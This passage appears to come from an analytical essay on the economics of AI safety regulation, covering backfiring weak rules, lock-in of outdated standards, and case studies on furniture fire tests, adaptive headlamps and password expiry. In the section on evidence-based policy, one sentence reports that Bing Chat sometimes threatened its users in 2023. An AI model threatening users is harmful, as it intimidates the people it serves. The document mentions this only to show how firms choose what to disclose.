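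With only two or three firms, they may not even need to agree to hold back improvements. Each can see that if it improves, its rival's limit will tighten, the rival will improve, and its own limit will then tighten too. The firms also have to be similar enough to compare, or a limit based on their average penalizes a firm for serving riskier customers. Few companies can train the most capable AI models, so yardstick competition would be fragile among the developers whose safety matters most. It might work better among the many firms that build applications on those models.

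### When one firm relies on another's safety work

Those application firms raise a different problem, because the safety of their products depends partly on someone else's earlier work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model for one field, such as medicine. In the model, a regulator announces minimum safety levels. The developer then chooses how much to invest in performance and safety, the specialist adds to both, and the two share the revenue. Either can walk away, leaving both with nothing.

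In their basic example, the firms split the revenue equally, revenue equals final performance plus final safety, and each firm's cost is the square of what it contributes to performance plus the square of what it contributes to safety. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. The formulas give these results under four possible rules:

| Minimum safety level | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
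|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.3 for the developer, 0.6 for the specialist | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

A minimum of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeded it. Before the rule, the developer spent 0.0625 on safety and received half of 0.5, a net gain of 0.1875. Now it can spend nothing, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 alone, and receive half of 0.4, which is 0.2. The specialist does only the minimum because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 raises safety, although the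 specialist pays for all of it.

The last row is more hopeful, because minimum levels for both firms raise safety and both profits. Both firms would have been better off investing more from the start, but neither could rely on the other to do it. The specialist moves last and would have broken any promise to invest more. The minimums hold both firms to the higher investment. The firms' combined profit is highest when the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, which is twice the safety they would choose without regulation.

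Laufer and colleagues prove that every game with quadratic costs has some weak rule that backfires, provided both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Bargaining over revenue shares does not remove the problem. In 49,686 simulated games with different rules and shares, backfiring rules appeared under each of three standard ways of reaching a bargain. Rules that target only the developer do not backfire.

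The model relies on many assumptions. Safety is a single number that both firms and the regulator can observe, and customers pay more for a safer product. The developer can predict exactly how the specialist will respond, and both firms either comply fully or leave the market. The specialist can add to safety but never reduce it, although the paper acknowledges that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Most of the analysis has only one developer and one specialist, so the specialist cannot switch to a more careful developer. This is probably the most important omission, because a developer that stopped investing in safety could lose customers to one that kept investing.

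In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to food safety. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers may relax their checks. He cautions that the paper's model does not measure any existing law and cannot show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

### Lobbying for rules that rivals cannot meet

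In the table, the developer makes its highest profit when a strict rule applies only to the specialist. A developer in that position has good reason to support regulation that applies only to others. In the first version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues observe that large technology companies have welcomed or even encouraged some proposals for AI regulation.

Firms can also use rules against direct competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. If a rule drives a small competitor out of the market, a large AI developer gains whenever the customers it picks up are worth more than the cost of complying, even if the rule makes nobody safer.

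Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler gave a famous example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). A power station can emit less sulphur by burning low-sulphur coal, which mostly comes from the western United States, or by fitting scrubbers. In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired power stations to remove a percentage of the sulphur whatever coal they burned, so in practice even those burning low-sulphur coal needed scrubbers. Producers of high-sulphur eastern coal and environmental groups had supported this requirement. A plain limit on emissions would have let each power station choose the cheaper method.

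An AI developer could similarly press for a rule that prescribes its own safety technique. A performance standard would prevent that, but the developer could still argue for a benchmark on which its models happen to do well.

This self-interest can also help the regulator, because it counters the ratchet effect. The developer that held back its good score stood to gain 3 and lose 4 from publishing it. If the tighter limit would also drive out a competitor whose customers are worth 2, the developer gains 1 overall by publishing, so it will tell the regulator what the rest of the industry would prefer to hide. The regulator can accept the evidence without accepting the firm's draft of the rule. It should repeat the measurement on a test that the firm did not design, and find out whether the competitors that fail are unsafe or just use a different method.

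## Why a wrong or outdated standard stays in force

A firm that profits from a standard will defend it, but a bad standard can also survive when every firm that uses it would prefer another, because switching costs too much or requires coordination. Economists call this lock-in. Duan's cycle has to overcome both lock-in and legal obstacles, since finding a better standard through a benchmark does not ensure that anyone adopts it.

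### Ten users and a better standard

Suppose ten AI developers follow the same safety standard. It is worth 4 to each of them, plus 1 for every developer that uses it, so each gets 14. Someone then publishes a better standard, worth 7 plus 1 per user. If all ten switched, each would get 17. But a developer that switches alone gets only 8, so nobody wants to go first, even though all ten agree that the new standard is better.

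The extra 1 per user represents benefits that depend on what other developers choose. For safety standards, these are mainly comparable scores, trained auditors and accepted certificates. A developer that reports its results on an unfamiliar honesty benchmark can't show customers that it beats its rivals, because the rivals have published scores on a different one. It may also struggle to find an auditor who knows the benchmark, and foreign buyers may not recognise the certificate. These problems would mostly disappear if enough developers switched.

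| Developers that have already switched | Value to the next one of staying | Value to the next one of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 13 |

Once four developers have switched, the rest will follow without being paid. Somebody would have to pay the first three at least 6, 4 and 2 (12 in total) and the fourth a token amount. The ten developers together would gain 30. But a grant of 5 to any developer that switched would achieve nothing, because switching alone would still be worth only 13, less than staying with the old standard. This is one reason why *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in.

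The developers might switch standards without any payment if each knew what the others wanted. In 1985, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get stuck with a standard they dislike. The first firm switches because it can work out that the others will follow. If firms are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for another to start, and the industry can keep a standard that all of them dislike. Talking to each other helps if the firms want the same standard, but can make the problem worse if they don't.

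When users must change over gradually, the first to switch also bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility, as Farrell and Saloner (1986) pointed out in a second article, *Installed Base and Compatibility*. They call the resulting reluctance "excess inertia". They also describe the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which an industry moves to a new standard too readily because nobody counts the loss to users left behind on the old one. For example, a hospital with an older AI system might find that auditors no longer certify it.

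The ten developers' payoffs leave out the public. If the new standard prevented injuries, and this was worth 100 to other people, each developer would still compare only 14 with 17. If switching also reduced each developer's payoff by 4, it would be in all their interests to keep the old standard, although society would lose by it. A regulator therefore can't infer that a safety standard is good because the industry is content with it.

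### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known account of how everyone ends up on the same standard is *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). It traces the ordinary keyboard layout to the 1860s and 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Other designs had eliminated jamming, and some used a layout whose main row contained ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

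David argues that QWERTY became locked in because touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and people learned it on QWERTY machines. He names three conditions that together produced the lock-in. A keyboard was useful only with a typist who knew it (technical interrelatedness). QWERTY machines and QWERTY typists each became more valuable as the other became more common (economies of scale). Typists could not easily relearn, so their training was a nearly irreversible investment. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

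An AI developer can probably run an unfamiliar safety benchmark within days, but an auditor's training, a regulator's guidance and several years of past scores are much harder to replace. Developers will therefore tend to report the scores that auditors already understand.

Arthur showed how chance can decide which standard wins. In the model that Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out, two kinds of adopter arrive in random order and choose between techniques A and B. One kind naturally prefers A, the other B, and both techniques become more useful as more people adopt them. An adopter who prefers A gets:

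a + r × n<sub>A</sub> from technique A, or b + r × n<sub>B</sub> from technique B

Here a is larger than b, r is the gain from each earlier adoption, and n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> count the earlier adopters of each technique. This person gives up A once B's lead, n<sub>B</sub> − n<sub>A</sub>, exceeds (a − b)/r. In the numerical version that Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, a is 10, b is 8 and r is 0.1, so the critical lead is 20. The lead goes up and down at random, like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, until it passes 20 in either direction and everybody from then on chooses the leading technique.

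Neither technique is better for everyone in that version, but in another, everyone has the same preferences and the outcome is clearly worse. Technique A is worth 10 to the first adopter and B is worth 4, but for every ten adoptions A gains 1 and B gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody tries B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31. The same could happen if developers had to choose between a simple multiple-choice safety test that works tolerably from the first day and a realistic simulation that becomes reliable only after many laboratories have used it and corrected its faults.

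*Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis on choosing technologies in sequence, found in simulations that stronger learning effects tend to bring earlier lock-in and a higher chance of locking in an inferior technology. It also presents nuclear power as a case study. Cowan (1990) told the same history in *Nuclear Power Reactors*: the US Navy developed light-water reactors for submarines, so that design had a large head start when a civilian market appeared. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other designs. But nobody developed the alternatives as much or built them in comparable numbers, so the claim that they are better rests on engineering judgement.

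### The dispute over how common harmful lock-in is

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the leading critics of these theories, accept that history matters. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) distinguishes three cases. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people later regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. Only the third involves a feasible improvement that people fail to make, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that nobody has found convincing evidence of this in private markets.

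Their distinction affects how to read the ten-developer example. If switching costs each developer 2, a joint switch is worth 15 to each, compared with 14 for staying. Staying is then a mistake that someone could correct, provided that organising the switch costs less than the developers' total gain of 10. If switching costs each developer 4, a joint switch is worth only 13 to each, so replacing the old standard would make them worse off, even though that standard is technically inferior.

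They also think markets can escape lock-in in ways that Arthur's model excludes. His adopters cannot wait, they ignore what later adopters will do, and nobody owns either technique. In a real market, the owner of technique B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money once it became popular. In the ten-developer example, the owner of the better standard would pay 12 if it expected to collect more than that in fees.

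The typewriter is a weak example of serious waste. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard recovered the cost within ten days. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed these experiments to be dubious and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, estimated it at about 10 per cent. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that retraining would not pay, but thinks David still has some support for the claim that history left people with a slightly worse keyboard.

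Defenders of the theory reply that foresight is often poor when a standard is new. An industry may settle on technique A and learn that B would have been better only after switching has become too expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis would put this in their second category, where everyone acted efficiently given what they knew. That is a fair judgement of the people involved, but a regulator choosing an AI safety standard would still want to avoid the outcome. In a later reply to critics, David added that the harm is hard to judge because doing so means comparing actual events with a course of events that never happened.

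British coal wagons are a stronger case than keyboards. Railways kept using very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century, long after larger ones had become practical. One historian has defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries. Another found few such customers and estimated that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Puffert finds the second historian's work more persuasive. Replacing a few wagons would have saved little, because most of the savings depended on replacing a large proportion of them.

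Regulation made the problem worse. Many of the wagons belonged to mines and other private owners, and the rules required the railways either to carry even outdated ones at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The rules had made sense in the nineteenth century, when they protected wagon owners from exploitation by the railways. After the Second World War, the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared. Puffert thinks this probably meets even Liebowitz and Margolis's test, although nobody has worked out whether changing the rules earlier would have been worth the trouble.

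Safety standards are more like the wagons than the keyboards, because usually nobody owns one in a way that would make it profitable to pay its first users. Firms also cannot abandon an old standard that a regulation requires. Liebowitz and Margolis limit their finding to private markets and write that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". They add that in law, where judges follow precedent, the absence of path dependence seems to need a special explanation. Their scepticism is a good reason to doubt stories about inferior products, but it gives little reason to expect that outdated binding rules will be replaced.

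Regulators can also see lock-in where there is none. The European Commission predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its competitors, a forecast that Spulber (2008) calls fundamentally flawed and badly wrong. An official who wrongly expects one AI benchmark to dominate might intervene unnecessarily. Some coordination problems also resolve without intervention. North American railways had six widely used track gauges by the 1870s and moved quickly to a single one as long-distance traffic grew, partly because independent companies cooperated.

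### How the law keeps an old standard in place

Laws often refer to a particular edition of a standard. When a US federal regulation incorporates a private standard, only the approved edition is binding until the agency amends the regulation. This stops a private committee from changing the law by publishing a new edition, but it also means that firms may have to follow an edition the committee has replaced. If each of the ten developers faced a penalty of 5 for leaving the old standard, even a switch by all of them would be worth only 12.

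Amending a regulation takes time. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the significant ones and prepare to defend the result in court. If it loses, as the EPA did over brick kilns, it has to start again. An agency with limited staff may reasonably leave a mediocre old rule in place and work on a hazard that has no rule, but old rules accumulate when it does this repeatedly.

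Delay matters more when technology moves quickly. If a test stays useful for two years and an agency needs four to replace it, the rule will be out of date for half its life, even if the agency starts work on the replacement the day the rule takes effect. Hiring more staff might shorten the four years, but the agency would still need to hear objections.

Legal protection gives firms a reason to prefer the old standard. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car argued that it should have had an airbag. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the federal safety standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. American courts often give companies less protection than this, treating compliance only as evidence of reasonable care. EU product law is more systematic. Under its "presumption of conformity", a firm that follows a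 standard cited for the purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A firm may use a better method instead, but it then has to prove that the method meets those requirements.

Such protection can outweigh the technical advantage of a new standard. If it is worth 5 to each of the ten developers, staying is worth 19 and a joint switch only 17. The developers will not switch until the new standard offers the protection too. Until then, their lawyers would probably advise them to oppose the change, since supporting a stricter standard could look like admitting that the current one is inadequate.

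Money already spent on compliance has a similar effect. Suppose a laboratory's old test equipment costs 2 a year to run, while new equipment would cost 5 a year including the purchase price. The laboratory will keep the old equipment unless the new test is worth at least 3 a year more to it. Puffert regards this kind of persistence as trivial because it ends when the equipment wears out. But past spending can also protect established developers from competition. If they each spent 50 to meet the old standard and a newcomer could meet its replacement for 10, they have a reason to defend the old standard however long their equipment lasts, because it makes a newcomer spend 40 more.

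Certifiers have their own interest in keeping the old test. A company that certifies products has trained its staff and perhaps built laboratories around a particular method, and it collects a fee for each certificate. It also knows the test better than almost anyone, so a standards committee will want its experts and will find their objections to a change hard to dismiss. Those objections may be sincere, because someone who has spent ten years refining a test is likely to believe in it.

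However, certifiers can also gain from revising a standard, because a revision may oblige every customer to pay for a new certificate. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, acknowledge that overly frequent updates can lead to compliance fatigue and "certification churn". A certifier might therefore resist a different test that made its equipment useless but welcome small, regular revisions to a familiar one, which would make the standard look up to date to outsiders.

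These causes usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Some are easier to remove than others. A government can amend the law to change a citation or transfer legal protection, but auditors will still need time to learn a new test.

### Acting early or waiting

Even if bad standards are hard to remove, a regulator that waits until it knows which standard is right may act too late. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so much a part of economic life that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended favoring decisions that people can correct later.

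A simple calculation shows how much the cost of correction matters. Suppose a wrong AI safety standard costs society 10 a year, having no standard costs 6, and the right standard costs nothing. After one year, everyone learns which standard is right. A regulator that waits pays 6 and then chooses correctly. A regulator that acts now pays nothing if its first choice is right. If the choice is wrong, it pays 10 for the first year plus the cost of revision, R. When p is the chance of choosing correctly, acting has the lower expected cost if:

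(1 − p) × (10 + R) < 6

| Chance that the first choice is right | Acting now is better if revision costs less than |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 (waiting is always at least as good) |
| 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 90% | 50 |

A regulator that is right half the time should act only if the revision cost is below 2. If a benchmark raises the regulator's chance of being right to 80 per cent, the regulator can accept a revision cost of up to 20. This supports Duan's case for benchmarks, because better information makes early action less risky even when standards are difficult to change. A low revision cost also makes early action less risky, and it protects the regulator when the benchmark is wrong.

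The calculation holds only if the regulator corrects its mistake. If lock-in prevents any revision, a standard with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected loss of 2 a year for as long as it lasts, while waiting has a one-time loss of 6. Acting first would then be better only if the standard were needed for less than three years.

It also assumes that the truth becomes known after one year, whatever the regulator does. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute this kind of assumption in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Responding to researchers and politicians who want strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt policies that are hard to undo, they agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that the available evidence is biased and that waiting will not necessarily improve it.

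The evidence is biased partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a good safety record can be misleading just before an unprecedented accident. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues add that technology companies fund much of the research, and they compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. The comparison shows that such calls can serve an industry's interests, not that any particular call is insincere or mistaken.

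Casper and colleagues usefully separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or commission independent risk assessments. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

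The invented example shows the value of collecting evidence while waiting. If nobody collects evidence and the truth takes three years to emerge, waiting costs 18. If the regulator delays choosing a substantive standard but adopts a reporting rule that costs 1 a year and reveals the truth after one year, the total cost is 7.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures. In response to the objection that these would burden developers, they note that leading companies have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. They also consider the harm from occasionally requiring unnecessary registration practically negligible. This is plausible for a single form but less convincing for a whole system of assessments and reports, which would create its own specialist auditors, habits and fees. Process rules can also become locked in, and a rule that keeps requiring the wrong information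 could be hard to notice because nobody would be obviously breaking it.

Averaging losses treats a small chance of catastrophe like any other loss, although no later revision can undo a catastrophe. The people harmed by a bad standard may also not be the developers who pay to revise it, so a revision can be worthwhile for society and still fail politically. If a regulator waits to set a standard, developers will adopt their own tests, train staff to use them and publish scores, and the regulator's first standard may then have to displace an existing one.

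A regulator may also overestimate how much it has learned from a benchmark. Suppose revision carries a loss of 10, and the regulator believes it has an 80 per cent chance of being right when the true chance is still 50 per cent. It will act because it expects a loss of 4 from acting and 6 from waiting, but the true expected loss from acting is 10.

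## Three standards that outlasted their evidence: furniture fires, headlamps and passwords

California relied on a misleading fire test for furniture from 1975 until 2013. American car rules kept out a better headlamp for 16 years after Europe allowed it, and many employers made people change their passwords regularly, which did little to stop intruders. Good evidence against each rule existed years before anyone changed it, so the three cases help show how much a better benchmark could have achieved.

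### Furniture foam and the 12-second flame

A 1972 law required all upholstered furniture sold in California to be fire retardant and left a state bureau to define the term. The bureau did so in 1975 with Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), whose main test exposed uncovered foam to a small open flame for 12 seconds. The bulletin prescribed no material, so the bureau regarded it as a performance standard. In practice, most manufacturers passed by adding flame-retardant chemicals to polyurethane foam, which was the cheapest and most convenient method according to a 2012 memo from the California State Assembly. No other state had a flammability rule for home furniture, but Scientific American reports that TB 117 effectively set the standard for foam across the country.

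TB 117 tested bare foam, but in a real fire the cover fabric ignites first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the one in the test. The California Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2013), which explained why the bureau wanted to replace TB 117, accepted this criticism. It cited a National Bureau of Standards study that found no significant difference between untreated foam and foam made to pass the test. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had also found that lightly treated foam could make the damage from a smouldering cigarette worse. The bureau estimated that upholstered furniture fires killed about 50 Californians a year, and that 44 of these deaths were related to smoking. TB 117 therefore tested the wrong part of the sofa with the wrong source of ignition, an open flame.

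Much of this was already known. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, pointed out that the fire scientist Vytenis Babrauskas had published a comparison of finished furniture in 1983. He burned pieces that were identical except for their foam, which met TB 117 in some and was untreated in others. He found no difference in the peak heat release rate, the most heat a fire gives off in any second and the usual measure of its severity.

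Blum and Babrauskas, in *Flame Retardants in Furniture*, add that treated foam took no longer to reach that peak, so it gave people no extra time to escape. They also report that fire deaths fell no faster in California than in states without a furniture standard. But if manufacturers sold treated foam nationwide, death rates could have fallen together even if the foam worked, because people in other states had it too. The comparison still has some value because people's bodies and household dust contained more pentaBDE, a common retardant, in California than elsewhere, which suggests that treated furniture was more common there.

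Blum and Babrauskas describe the retardants as either toxic or lacking adequate health information. According to a State of Connecticut report, California and ten other states banned pentaBDE in 2003. But the flame test remained in force, so manufacturers still needed to add retardants to the foam. One of the other retardants they used was TDCPP, which many states later banned from children's products and furniture.

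The industries that supplied the chemicals defended open-flame testing. BSEF's *Flame Retardants help slow down the spread of fire*, a page from the bromine industry's association, cites tests by two researchers at the Southwest Research Institute in which flames spread 25 per cent more slowly through treated foam. The Vinyl Institute's *How is California lowering furniture fire safety* called the state's reasons for change false. Slower flames would be a benefit if the result held for finished furniture with the amount of retardant that TB 117 required. Blum and Babrauskas say it did not, and that fire spread through treated and untreated furniture in visually identical ways. Blum isn't neutral either, since she founded an institute that campaigns against these chemicals, but her position is supported by results from federal laboratories, which had no commercial interest in the question.

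Other supporters of the test had different motives. The Connecticut report, drawing on a 2012 newspaper investigation, describes how fire marshals lent their credibility to calls for flame retardants in more household goods. This suited cigarette makers because it drew attention away from cigarettes as a cause of fires.

State senator Mark Leno had already tried and failed to change the test through legislation. The newspaper investigation embarrassed the industry, and in June 2012 Governor Jerry Brown told the bureau to rewrite the standard. The replacement, TB 117-2013, dropped the open flame and tested whether cover fabrics, barriers and fillings resisted smouldering. The bureau adapted the method from a voluntary test that had existed since the late 1990s, and estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of American manufacturers already complied with that test. The new standard was therefore easy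 to adopt, but it demanded little of most firms.

The bureau also proposed to exempt 17 kinds of baby product, including highchairs and car seats, because they posed no serious fire hazard. The California Code of Regulations has required foam that shops sell to the public to meet the new test since January 2015. Congress made TB 117-2013 a federal standard in 2020 and named that edition in the statute, so correcting it again may require an Act of Congress.

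### Headlamps that fitted neither category

The lights on every new American car must comply with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces. For decades the standard provided for two headlamp beams: an upper beam, which lights the road far ahead but dazzles people, and a lower beam, which is safe for oncoming drivers but lights less of the road. An adaptive headlamp keeps the upper beam on, detects other vehicles with sensors, and dims only the parts of the beam that would shine at them. The result is neither an upper nor a lower beam, so manufacturers could not certify it. Europe has permitted these lamps since 2006, according to *NHTSA Issues Final Rule Allowing Adaptive Driving Beam Headlights* (2022) by SEMA, an American trade association for car parts.

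In 2013, Toyota petitioned NHTSA to allow adaptive headlamps. The agency published a proposal in October 2018, Congress ordered it to issue a final rule in the 2021 infrastructure law, and the rule appeared in February 2022. The process took almost nine years, more than half of that before the proposal. Nobody appears to have campaigned to keep adaptive headlamps out, as chemical companies did to defend TB 117, and NHTSA agreed that the headlamps could prevent crashes.

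NHTSA lacked a test it could use. According to IGARR's *Update of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for lamps, reflective devices* (2022), the agency considered the European procedure, which includes a drive on public roads, and decided that the criteria were not objective enough. It also considered a test from SAE, the engineers' society, and followed it in many respects but not all. NHTSA was strict because American law requires car safety standards to be objective. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company and the agency must be able to run the same test and get the same answer. In Europe an authority approves the equipment before anyone sells it, which leaves more room for an examiner's judgement.

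The new test then became an obstacle too. In Mobility Engineering's *Forvia Hella ready to light the night with ADB* (May 2026), Antonio Pantoja of the lighting supplier Hella explains that European approval of a headlamp covers any car fitted with it, while in the United States each model has to pass separately. If Cadillac wanted the same Hella lamps on a saloon and a large SUV, it would have to test both. Pantoja would sell more lamps under an easier rule, but carmakers say much the same. Vanguardia's *Finalmente, los faros inteligentes van llegando poco a poco a los autos* (September 2026) reports that all ten manufacturers it contacted called the federal rules demanding. Carlos Montes, lighting manager at the electric-vehicle maker Rivian, had introduced adaptive headlamps at Jaguar Land Rover and found the American requirements much stricter, because NHTSA wants measurable criteria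 instead of individual impressions.

In December 2024, NHTSA rejected all petitions to reconsider the rule (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment*, 2024). By October 2026, very few vehicles in the United States had adaptive headlamps, although newer Tesla and Rivian models did, according to Land Line's *NHTSA looks to dim headlight glare*. Those models show that the test can be passed, but Tesla and Rivian each sell only a few models, so testing every model separately probably costs them less than it would cost a large manufacturer.

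The 2022 rule is a performance standard based on how much light reaches other drivers. It should have been an improvement on a rule built around two fixed beams, but it replaced a ban with a test that most manufacturers have not tried to pass or have struggled with. A performance standard can exclude a good technology almost as effectively as a design standard if the test is too expensive or differs too much from what other countries require.

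NHTSA has now decided to try again, and a committee of up to 18 people from manufacturers, safety organisations and research institutions will negotiate a new version of the lighting standard, according to Shepardson's *US agency to rewrite rules to address vehicle headlight glare* (2026). Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said that current standards "do not allow automakers to deploy the latest safety-improving lighting technologies". The standard has allowed adaptive headlamps since 2022, but most carmakers are still in roughly the position he describes. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA révisera les normes américaines sur les phares* (2026) says the review will consider bringing American requirements closer to international ones.

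NHTSA also proposed removing some older design rules in a separate notice, which The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) dates to 23 October. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* lists them. One specifies which beam must sit above the other. Another requires manufacturers to test certain headlamps at exactly 12.8 volts, although LED systems may work at a different voltage.

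It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. Shepardson cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which glare was a factor in only one or two of every 1,000 night-time crashes across 11 states, far fewer than involved poor visibility. The main harm was therefore probably that drivers saw less of the road, since many would have been using the lower beam where an adaptive lamp could have lit the road properly.

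### Passwords with an expiry date

Requiring regular password changes is meant to limit how long a thief can use a stolen password. The requirement was reasonable when computers were so slow that cracking a password could take months. By 2010 it had been standard practice for more than 25 years, and many organisations also required a mix of letters, digits and symbols.

Many readers of NIST's guidance from the early 2000s concluded that the agency wanted complicated passwords that changed often. The guidance estimated a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It gave a typical eight-character password chosen by a user 18 bits, or about 262,000 guesses. A rule requiring capitals and non-letters added six bits, which multiplied the estimated number of guesses by 64. But people tend to satisfy such a rule predictably, by putting a capital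 at the start and a digit or exclamation mark at the end. The guidance also covered the chance that an attacker would guess a password during its lifetime, and changing passwords more often reduces that chance.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of whether password expiry works. Their university, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, required everyone to choose a new password every three months. It gave them 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the scrambled form in which computers store them. They cracked as many as they could and kept the 7,752 accounts for which they had cracked at least one password that the user later replaced.

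They then took an old password from each account and tried to guess a later one by making small changes. A user might turn "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", or "dance#7" into "dance#78". Their program learned from four-fifths of the accounts which changes to try first, then attacked the remaining fifth, and repeated this until it had attacked every account. The most thorough version combined up to three changes from a list of 534.

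That version found 41 per cent of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. The attacker needs something like a stolen encrypted file, which allows millions of guesses, whereas a login page usually locks after a few mistakes. For login pages, Zhang and colleagues report breaking 17 per cent of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average, but that average covers only the accounts they eventually broke. With a limit of five guesses, the attack succeeded on 13 per cent of accounts, and with ten, on 18 per cent. The success rate of the unlimited attack rose from 41 to 63 per cent when the user had previously made a predictable change.

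Stronger passwords gave less protection than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into five groups by NIST's password-strength score. The unlimited attack broke 54 per cent of the weakest group and 22 per cent of the next, but 40 to 44 per cent of each of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who worked hard on one good password may not want to do it again three months later.

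The study leaves out 2,622 accounts whose passwords were too hard to crack. If none of them had been vulnerable, the overall success rate would have been about 31 per cent instead of 41. Expiry defeated the attack in most accounts, whereas an attacker who knows a password that never changes can get in every time. The case against expiry therefore depends partly on its side effects, such as people choosing simpler passwords or writing them down. Zhang and colleagues could not measure whether expiry weakens passwords, because they had no comparable accounts without it. Their results show that expiry helps much less than its supporters had assumed, but not that it does more harm than good.

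NIST changed its advice in 2017 to say that organisations should not require regular password changes. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) strengthened "should not" to "shall not", making this a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the document. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that somebody has obtained the password. They may no longer require passwords to mix character types. The revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST's project page (2025).

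The old rule survived because other organisations had copied it into their own requirements. In 2016 Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, asked the agency's social media staff why they were telling the public to change passwords often. According to Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says*, they answered that it must be good advice because the agency made its own staff change theirs every 60 days. When Cranor raised this with the agency's senior information officers, they asked for research, and she gave them the North Carolina study.

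The payment card industry has its own security standard, which binds businesses through their contracts. Its 2022 version still required password changes every 90 days on accounts protected only by a password, unless the business continuously assessed the account's security. A shop that wanted to accept cards could not ignore this requirement by citing NIST's advice. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) observes that the familiar rules date from past security concerns. Even so, a manager will probably never have to explain keeping a rule, but will have to explain dropping one if a break-in soon follows.

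### Would a better benchmark have helped?

The delays varied a good deal, even when counted only to the first official change.

| Rule | Early evidence or better technology | First official change | Delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-flame test for foam | 1983: comparison of finished furniture | 2013 | 30 years | Opposition from chemical companies |
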